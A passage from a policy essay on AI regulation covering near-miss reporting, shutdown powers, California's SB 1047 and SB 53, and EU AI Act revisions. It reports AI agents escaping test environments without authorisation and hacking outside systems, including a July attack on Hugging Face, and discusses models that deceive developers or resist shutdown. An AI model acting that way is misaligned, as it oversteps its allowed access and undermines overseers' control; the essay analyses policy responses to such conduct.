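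Legislators may also respond to a different danger from the one the incident revealed. The model most responsible for the July attack was an internal research model, and the attack happened during testing. The rule in Warner's bill that gave officials 45 days with each model before release would not have applied to a model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The bill also required safety plans, which might have helped. The 1962 law had the same problem, because its costliest rule was about something other than safety.

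A frightening incident can also provoke a response much larger than the danger, as swine flu did in 1976. With AI, officials might ban a whole class of useful systems because one failed. Anyone who wants to prevent that should write the emergency rules beforehand, while people are calm enough to argue about their drawbacks.

### Learning from near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation shows why near misses are worth collecting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely cleared the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1976, NASA began to run a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Pilots who promptly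 report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

There was a similar interval at OpenAI, whose staff saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, or any other company or regulator. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had also dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside body with a record of the May events might have asked harder questions before OpenAI resumed testing, though it might equally have missed the importance of those events, as OpenAI did.

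Such events are common enough to be useful. After the attack, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR had already recorded dozens of others across the major AI companies. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached from test environments into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

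A regulator can learn faster from near misses than from disasters because there are more of them. Suppose AI companies have 30 near misses a year, each with a 1% chance of turning into a disaster. On average, there would be a disaster about every 40 months. If the number of near misses doubled to 60, a regulator that received reports of them would probably notice within a year. A regulator that counted only disasters would see one about every 20 months, and could need decades to be sure that anything had changed. However, a company that starts looking harder will find more near misses even if its models are no more dangerous, so regulators need to read the reports carefully, and companies will stop looking if officials punish high counts.

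Current arrangements depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did about the attack. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts events into incidents and hazards, and its entry *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) is based on press coverage. The monitor cannot classify an event that no journalist has heard about. California's SB 53 does require incident reports, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls might cover parts of the July attack.

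Warner's bill would have gone further, requiring developers to report a safety or security incident within 30 days, or within 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security. A legislature that also wanted reports of near misses could require one whenever a model reaches a system it was not supposed to reach, even if it does no damage. Companies could easily check whether this had happened, and the requirement would have covered what OpenAI's staff saw in late May.

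### Emergency shutdown powers

The American government has already shown that it can cut off a frontier model within hours. On 12 June, a month before the attack, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the Commerce Department issued the order using its powers over exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access.

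Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. It believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the technique had uncovered only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making this case, and officials may have known more than they shared. But because the government published no standard of evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was prudent or a harmful false alarm. Roll Call (2026) later described the block as temporary.

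Two proposals would give this sort of power a clearer basis. The older is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July with a Republican co-sponsor. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to shut down their models or cut off users. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act, but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Any company given an order would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

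The bill counts any of these as a covered incident:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- a model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a system that monitors it or can shut it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

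All four exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is reasonable, because testers have to be free to provoke bad behaviour. But the July attack began in a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the power did not apply. The government could have replied that the test ended once the agents reached Hugging Face, and the two sides might have spent the emergency arguing about what counted as testing. A better exclusion would cover only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

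The last item on the list, by contrast, is too broad. Read literally, it could include a customer-service agent that gives refunds against its instructions. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which limits the harm a broad definition can do, but a company could not easily predict when the government might step in. The bill also requires the government to wait for an incident, because the Secretary can use the power only after deciding that one "has occurred". A test result showing that a model could escape would not be enough.

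On 18 November, a panel of experts convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended, as part of a wider programme, that state officials be able to order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Making refusal the trigger respects companies that act responsibly and gives officials a fairly clear fact to establish. But a shutdown order depends on someone knowing about the problem, so it would not have helped in July. OpenAI took nine days to notice the problem, then began stopping the test runs.

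OpenAI's new internal rules address that delay, and a government could borrow from them. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule sets in advance what counts as enough evidence, who decides and how long they have. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI puts at about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warned after the attack that better security is not a complete answer.

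Stopping one internal experiment on doubt alone does little harm, but cutting off a model that hundreds of millions of people use should require more than that. A statute could let one named official halt an internal run, or restrict a single function of a public model, for 72 hours on reasonable suspicion. Anything longer or broader would need written findings and a judge's approval, which would also partly meet Cruz's objection.

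The House bill does not require companies or officials to practise shutting down a model. A yearly drill could measure how long the last copy takes to stop after an official gives the order, and test whether hospitals and power companies that rely on the model can switch to a backup. It would also show officials which models they cannot stop because people have already downloaded the weights.

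## Gathering evidence before setting binding standards

A shutdown power helps officials only if they find out that something has gone wrong. A legislature can therefore start by requiring AI developers to disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents and leave employees free to raise the alarm. It can put off binding safety standards until officials have studied the results. In the earlier example about waiting, these requirements are meant to raise *q*, the chance of learning whether a technology is harmful, while people keep using it and so give up very little.

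California has followed this strategy since 2024. It is a good test case because most of the leading AI companies are based there and, according to Lawfare, it was the first American state to pass a law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The text published by the California Legislature required developers, before they started training a model, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill also required yearly outside audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and it let the Attorney General sue developers who broke its rules.

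Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models would give people "a false sense of security", since a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a risky setting. He wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and asked a group of experts to help the state develop them.

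Newsom's objection to the cost test soon looked right. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending, apparently, less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The legislature would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million figure. But that flaw was a reason to rewrite the definition, and Newsom's objection did not apply to the audits or the shutdown requirement. The law he signed a year later kept the compute threshold but dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement.

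### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025) takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers, who know the technology best, manage the risks and publish how they do it, while others check their claims. Published information about models, whistleblower protection, outside assessments, and a system for reporting harm after release would support this approach. The report also suggests legal protection for outside researchers who test models, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may not pursue a flaw.

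Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly because the science of testing AI is too young for the randomised trials that officials can often demand in medicine. They want policymakers to use historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and deliberate attacks on models, along with any harm that has already occurred. Accepting a well-run simulation as evidence lets policymakers act before anyone is harmed, which they couldn't do if they accepted only observed harm.

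The report also warns that early choices about a technology last, using the internet as its example. This is a reason for governments to act early, and equally a reason to avoid clumsy rules. The report does not settle how much evidence a binding rule should require.

Senator Scott Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow this advice. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the expanded bill as building on the report. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

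### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it uses and how it protects the model's weights. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish its reasons for any important change within 30 days of making it. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, no law required it to justify the change. A company that did the same now would have to publish its reasons, but the state could not reject them.

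A company that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Large developers must also summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, one of the few requirements in the law that apply before release.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to a September analysis by the California State Assembly (2025). Most losses of control count as critical incidents only if someone is hurt (see the previous section).

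SB 53's whistleblower rules are narrower than they sound. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people they cover. Winter and Bullock note that the new protection applies only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks. An engineer who maintains the training computers, for example, might notice agents passing messages they should not be able to send. Other state law protects the engineer who reports a crime, but the agents' behaviour may be dangerous without being illegal, and SB 53 would not protect the engineer if their job did not involve these risks.

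The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large.

The bill lost several stronger provisions in the legislature. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by technology companies and says the law gave up safety and liability provisions. A July version, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to consider.

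The table compares the vetoed bill and the law with the recommendations that Newsom's administration published in November 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety plan** | Developer writes one before training | Developer publishes one and chooses its own thresholds | Developers must meet baseline standards set by the state |
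| **Outside checks** | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Developers report more kinds of incident |
| **Shutdown** | Developer must be able to do it | No duty | Developer must be able to do it, and the state can order it |

SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. The state can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the law provides no independent tester to check whether the company has followed it.

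### What the law had produced by the autumn

SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom ordered a review in September 2026. Anyone could read the developers' frameworks and the reports that came with new models. Several of the companies had already published similar documents before the law, so the public gained less new information than one might expect from the list of duties. Here, the law helped mainly by making it an offence to quietly abandon a published promise.

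Most of the other information went to the state in confidence. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risks from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from the public records law. This confidentiality makes sense because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone repeat it, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything from the filings. The state's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027.

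The most useful evidence of 2026 reached the public instead through access that companies gave voluntarily. METR could measure the acceleration at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it in, and the outside investigators could read the transcripts of the July attack because OpenAI let them. Both companies could have refused, and SB 53 would not have empowered the state to send anyone else.

The fullest study of SB 53 in practice is *Trust but Verify*, published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step that others should follow. They think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Collecting information was the law's main purpose, so a central part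 of its work was unfinished after the first year.

Ziosi and colleagues also list choices California faces in putting the law into effect, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should rank incident reports by urgency. One company might write only "we test our models for dangerous capabilities", while another names the tests, the scores and the consequences. Both documents could count as published frameworks, but an inspector could check only the second. Ziosi and colleagues expect early answers to these questions to shape how California manages risk for years. New York and Illinois have copied much of the approach, so weak definitions in California could spread.

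(The study is well informed but not detached. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Cuéllar, who helped lead that report and belonged to the study's writing group, now works at Anthropic. Another member has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.)

### What moved the state

The summer's incidents had much more influence on California than any information collected under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the July attack on Hugging Face, which Wiener called a mistake. OpenAI had originally opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), but in August it asked for the state law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen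 its AI safety laws*).

Newsom issued his executive order on 18 September, 70 days after the attack began and almost two years after the veto. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) describes it as a response to growing public alarm over the incidents. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to put outside evaluators into AI companies, independently verify the companies' frameworks, and extend incident reporting to cases in which developers lose control of a model. It also asked them to consider a shutdown requirement, which had been in the bill he vetoed. The order imposed none of these measures on developers, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) makes clear for the shutdown requirement.

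Under the recommendations of 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also gain powers over shutdowns and self-improving AI. The Governor of California cited the dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments, and the companies' efforts to automate AI research.

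California already had some of the necessary laws. Newsom had recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for *independent verification organisations*, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The November report would make such checks compulsory for the most powerful models. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, noted in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, that the report left open who should choose and pay the verifiers. This gap is important because a verifier that depends on developers for its income may lose customers if it is stricter than its competitors, so it has a reason to pass their models.

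Newsom considered calling a special legislative session before leaving office. "I would love to do it. But I need a partner," he said in late November (Focal News, *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety*, 2026). The bills instead waited for the regular session. On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. The state would assign the evaluators, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards and verification from January.

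SB 53 shortened the lead time, even though the information it produced seems to have persuaded few people. Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill 80 days after the order. She could amend an existing law, with an office that already received reports and companies that already had frameworks to check. A state starting from nothing would probably have needed longer.

It is harder to judge whether the veto was a mistake. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role two days after its own alert. The bill's audits, due to begin in 2026, might have revealed the warning signs of late May, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model most responsible used enough training compute to be covered. Waiting gave California a better design for outside checks, but the state will have gone at least two years without any compulsory ones.

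Congress could still interrupt this work. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would bar state laws on AI model development for three years. Unlike the 2025 proposal for a ten-year ban, the draft would create a federal framework to replace those laws. But three years is a long time to rely on one framework if AI research is speeding up, and states could not respond to evidence that the framework was too weak.

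### Radical optionality

The strategy that California followed has a more ambitious form. Winter and Bullock published *Radical Optionality* in April 2026, before the summer's attacks. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, while spending almost anything it takes to be able to regulate well later. Four assumptions support this:

1. AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
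2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or what benefits and dangers it will bring.
3. A technology of that power, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
4. Building institutions that can provide the oversight will take years, so governments have to start before the technology exists.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock favour improve what governments know. They distinguish *transparency*, publishing information for everyone, from *reporting*, giving it to officials in confidence. Governments need both, because publishing lets academics and rival companies read the information too, while confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned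 the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Winter and Bullock doubt that individual states can handle such sensitive material securely. That is a fair worry about California's confidential filings, but no federal office currently collects the same information by law.

They also want broader whistleblower protection, outside audits, more government testing, and better security against the theft of model weights. The government could encourage better security by setting standards and making compliance a condition of federal contracts. Above all, they want governments to hire more experts than they currently need. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as its American equivalent, and they think even that is far too little. One proposal is a reserve of private-sector specialists whom the government could call up in an emergency.

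They argue that the cost would fall mainly on taxpayers and hardly at all on innovation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, they reason, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition easily justifies the money. The arithmetic is plausible, since a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of helping is worthwhile if the help would be worth more than $20 billion, and preventing one disaster could be worth far more than that. But the same reasoning would justify nearly any programme, so it doesn't help a government decide which to fund first. Skilled people are also harder to find than money, and experts can't test models while they are reading company filings.

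### Against the market and against precaution

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market. They think excessive regulation of nuclear power denied people cheap, clean energy and led to many early deaths from air pollution. But they object that very few people would apply the same principle to nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important to armies as they expect, governments will step in regardless of people's views on regulation. An unprepared government is then likely to regulate badly, with rules that hurt companies without protecting anyone. So even people who dislike regulation have a reason to want competent regulators. This is a good argument, but it assumes that AI will become that powerful. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary business technology can consistently reject the argument.

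Winter and Bullock are equally opposed to strict precaution, which would ban a technology until its developer proves it safe. Every important new technology carries some danger, so the rule would forbid nearly all of them, and it ignores the harm that a ban can do. Some people reply that extinction is so bad that even a tiny chance outweighs any benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that if democracies stopped AI research, authoritarian states would continue it. As a rough guide, they prefer the historical record, in which new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

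The long record of beneficial inventions is weaker evidence than it seems, because we can infer little from it about the rare invention that could do permanent damage. The point about other countries is stronger, since one country's restraint may only change who takes the risk.

They also doubt that governments can write detailed rules in advance. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home music copying, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost immediately. This example supports delaying technical requirements, but not delaying the creation of a general power to intervene.

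### When nobody has to use the capacity

Winter and Bullock describe their measures as ways to prepare government to act, not as "weighty substantive authorities". They left out broader emergency powers because officials can abuse them. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

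The omission would slow a government's response. A government that followed *Radical Optionality* would already have the staff and might detect a danger sooner. But if a binding rule still needed a new statute, passing it would still take 18 months, as in the illustrative case. In that time, the length of tasks that AI can do would grow about 23-fold if it doubled every four months. Winter and Bullock do mention conditional rules, which take effect when a specified event happens and would remove much of the delay. These rules are the part of the programme that most resembles regulation, but the essay says much less about them than about information and hiring.

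Legal power isn't enough either, because officials can decline to use it. In 1999 a group of organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency had scientists, data and a statute on air pollution, but in 2003 it refused, partly because it thought the science was too uncertain. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that the agency had the power to regulate these gases and could not refuse for reasons unconnected with the statute. In December 2009, ten years after the request, the EPA formally found that the gases endangered the public. For most of that decade it had the capacity to act but no duty to make a decision it could defend.

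Better information about a danger is worth little if the government rarely acts on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government has a 30% chance of noticing a danger in time and, if it notices, a 25% chance of acting. It then prevents the harm 7.5% of the time. If better information raises the chance of noticing to 80%, the government still prevents the harm only 20% of the time. If it also becomes 75% likely to act on what it notices, it prevents the harm 60% of the time.

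If officials had to act on every warning, they would respond to many false alarms. A milder rule would require them to decide whether to act. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model had escaped from a test environment, the agency might have 30 days to use its powers or explain to a legislative committee why it would not. Companies could challenge a decision to act, and the public could hold someone responsible for waiting.

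Bullock's reaction to California's November report shows how quickly the balance can change. In April he and Winter favoured avoiding substantive regulation for the time being. Seven months later he praised the report, which recommends binding standards, shutdown powers and limits on recursive self-improvement. These positions are consistent, because the essay accepts that preparation may one day stop being sufficient. But it doesn't explain how to tell when that has happened, so two officials who fully agreed with the essay could disagree about whether preparation was still enough.

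### When asking for evidence becomes a way to delay

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize the demand for evidence more directly in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence highly, but they warn that too high a standard of proof will lead policymakers to systematically neglect certain risks. Harms that have not happened before are harder to document, and harms that are hard to measure get less attention. Companies also hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to release, so a legislature that waits for proof may depend on the companies it would regulate to provide it.

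Critics of waiting for more evidence point to tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries called for more research to delay regulation. The request was hard to oppose because more research was useful. These cases show that a call for evidence can sound the same whether it is sincere or tactical. They do not prove that AI companies are using the same tactic. Several now ask for stricter rules, and the science of AI risk is less settled than the link between smoking and cancer was by 1965.

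"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that regulation should first aim to gather evidence, which makes a lack of evidence a reason to act. It lists 15 goals for governments, including registering models, requiring outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. SB 53 partly fits this advice because it requires companies to produce evidence that a study commission could only have requested.

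California planned less carefully for what would come next. Newsom did not say in his veto message which findings would persuade him to sign a stronger bill, and SB 53 set no deadline for the legislature to decide whether its evidence justified binding standards. Without the attacks, the state could have gone on collecting reports for years, and each year's uncertainty would have been a reason to continue. Anyone who asks for more evidence should have to say what would change their mind, who will look for it and by when, because an official who can't say is probably not waiting for evidence.

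### Preparing society instead of choosing a moment

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan shift attention away from the developer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to determine how fast its effects arrive. They call societal *resilience*, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. (Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California Report, so the two approaches are clearly compatible.)

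Resilience includes many routine precautions. Hospitals can keep backups that intruders can't reach, banks can stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their orders. These precautions don't require knowing which AI model is dangerous or when it will appear, and most are useful even if the danger never comes. Suppose ransomware costs a region's hospitals $200 million a year, and better backups would prevent a third of that. Backups that cost $50 million a year would then prevent about $67 million in losses, a net saving of about $17 million, even if no AI system ever attacked a hospital.

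Resilience also protects people from models that no regulator controls, including open-weight models and those built abroad. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting AI to a few trusted companies could make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few systems and be exposed to the same faults.

The approach depends less on timing than a training limit does, but timing still matters. *Radical Optionality* cites reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, and notes that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal. Software companies can repair these flaws, but they need time to do it before attackers get the same tool. A rule that gave them early notice would be a form of resilience, and it would have to be in force before the release.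 Replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations also takes years, so a government that waits for a serious attack will be late with this defence too.

Some dangers could do more damage than society can recover from. Good backups would limit the damage from a swarm of agents like the one in July, but they would not help much against a system that people could no longer switch off or an engineered disease that spread faster than vaccines. Governments have little reason to delay spending on resilience while they argue about AI regulation, since most of that spending is worthwhile anyway. But they still need a way to stop developers from creating dangers that society could not absorb.

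## Writing rules that can be revised

Any rule strict enough to stop a developer will rest on evidence that next year's models may overturn. Collingridge (1980) expected this problem with every new technology and did not think better forecasting would solve it. He advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer decisions that are reversible, corrigible and flexible. Mistakes in such decisions show early and are easy to correct, which can matter more than being right at the start.

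Suppose a mistaken rule costs society $100 million a year until someone corrects it. Legislators could study the problem at length and write a detailed statute with a 30% chance of being wrong. If a mistake in the statute takes five years to discover and repeal, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 × $100 million, or $150 million. Or they could let an agency issue a rough version that has a 50% chance of being wrong but takes only 18 months to fix. The expected loss is then $75 million, half as much, even though the agency's rule is more likely to be wrong.

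Collingridge's advice applies to the technology as well as to the rule. Since nobody can recall a model's published weights, a rule on publishing them leaves more room for correction if it starts strict and loosens later. A company can switch off a hiring program, so it makes more sense to start with a light rule there and tighten it later.

### The legal tools

Legislators have several ways to make a rule revisable. These often differ in what happens when everyone is too busy or too divided to act.

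| Tool | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | Legislature, after officials report | Officials' evaluation of the rule | Usually years, since any change needs a new law | The rule stays |
| Sunset clause | Legislature | Whatever it has when the vote is due | On a fixed date | The rule ends |
| Delegated power | Agency, often subject to a veto | Its own monitoring and consultations | Months to years | The old rule stays |
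| Technical standard | Committee of experts, many from industry | Engineering practice | Often years for the first version | Companies must guess how to comply |
| Sandbox | Supervising authority and a company | One system's trial | Months | The law does not change |

A *review date* requires officials to examine a rule but does not require them to change it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. Its first evaluation of the whole Act is due by August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force.

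A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it, though they may renew it without reassessing it. The 2001 Patriot Act set 16 American surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, and after two short extensions Congress made 14 of them permanent. A sunset clause suits an emergency power that officials might abuse. It is riskier for a safety requirement, because a deadlocked legislature could let it lapse while the danger grows.

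Legislators can set a law's aim and let an agency change the details through a *delegated power*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, restates the terms on which the Commission holds such powers. They last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either body can revoke a power at any time, and can block a particular change within three months, or six if it asks for longer. In the United States, agencies usually have to publish a draft and answer comments before changing a rule. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes after the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, so Congress would need to spell out any power to update AI rules.

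Lawmakers can put the details in *technical standards* instead of the statute. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, and leaves European standards bodies to work out how a company can show this. A company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to have complied. Engineers can update the standard without new legislation, but the duty is vague until they finish the first version.

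A *sandbox*, the supervised trial described earlier, produces evidence about a rule before or while it applies. This evidence is limited because companies volunteer, and those that do are probably more careful than those that don't. A requirement that looks easy in a sandbox may therefore be hard for other companies. Someone also has to report what was learned to whoever writes the rule.

### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

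The AI Act uses all of these tools except a true sunset clause, so it is a good test of how they work together. The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by intended use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and putting strict duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because they have no single intended use.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal. EU governments had already begun drafting provisions on general-purpose systems, but negotiators worked out the final law's duties in 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models until late in the year. In December the negotiators agreed on documentation duties for nearly all general-purpose models and the stricter duties described earlier for those that pose systemic risk.

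The EU was lucky that its AI Act took so long to pass. The 2021 draft would have let the Commission add high-risk uses within the areas already listed, but not create duties for model developers. If the Act had passed within 18 months, the Commission could not have used these powers to cover ChatGPT, and the EU would have needed another law. Drafters can build in flexibility only for the kinds of change they anticipate. EU law also limits the Commission's delegated powers to changing the "non-essential elements" of an act.

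The EU AI Act's drafters anticipated that its compute threshold might become outdated. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or hardware, and also allows it to add benchmarks and other indicators. California's officials can only recommend such a change.

Even this power is slow to use compared with how quickly the technology changes. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they improve about 1.6-fold during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object, and 2.4-fold if they take six. The Commission also needs time beforehand to gather evidence and draft the change. It could allow for these delays by setting the figure it expects to need when the change takes effect. But someone has to decide that a change is necessary, and the Act doesn't say how outdated the figure must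 be first.

### The delay of 2026

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages to give companies and officials time to prepare. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which led to the July law, proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The standards for how to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise companies.

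The Commission originally proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with latest dates in case that never happened. Parliament and the Council dropped the confirmation requirement and made the latest dates the fixed start dates.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
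| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| A sandbox in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates let companies plan. They also remove an incentive for companies to delay the standards. Companies supply many of the experts who write them, and under the trigger, slow work would have postponed those companies' duties, up to the latest date. But fixed dates don't ensure that the standards will be ready on time. If they are late again in 2027, the EU will face the same choice.

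The sandboxes will now open only four months before the duties for uses such as hiring begin. A six-month trial would end too late to show that a requirement was unworkable before companies had to meet it.

The delay will also affect which systems are regulated after it ends. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A company that puts a hiring system on sale in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without ever meeting the duties. Postponing the start by 16 months therefore exempts another 16 months' worth of systems, and revising the date later would not undo this.

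The changes matter much less for frontier models. ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 remained on track, including full enforcement by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. So the EU postponed its rules for hiring software and medical devices but kept those for the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

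### Evidence or pressure

Politicians disagreed about the delay. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Several groups to their right complained that the changes did not go far enough.

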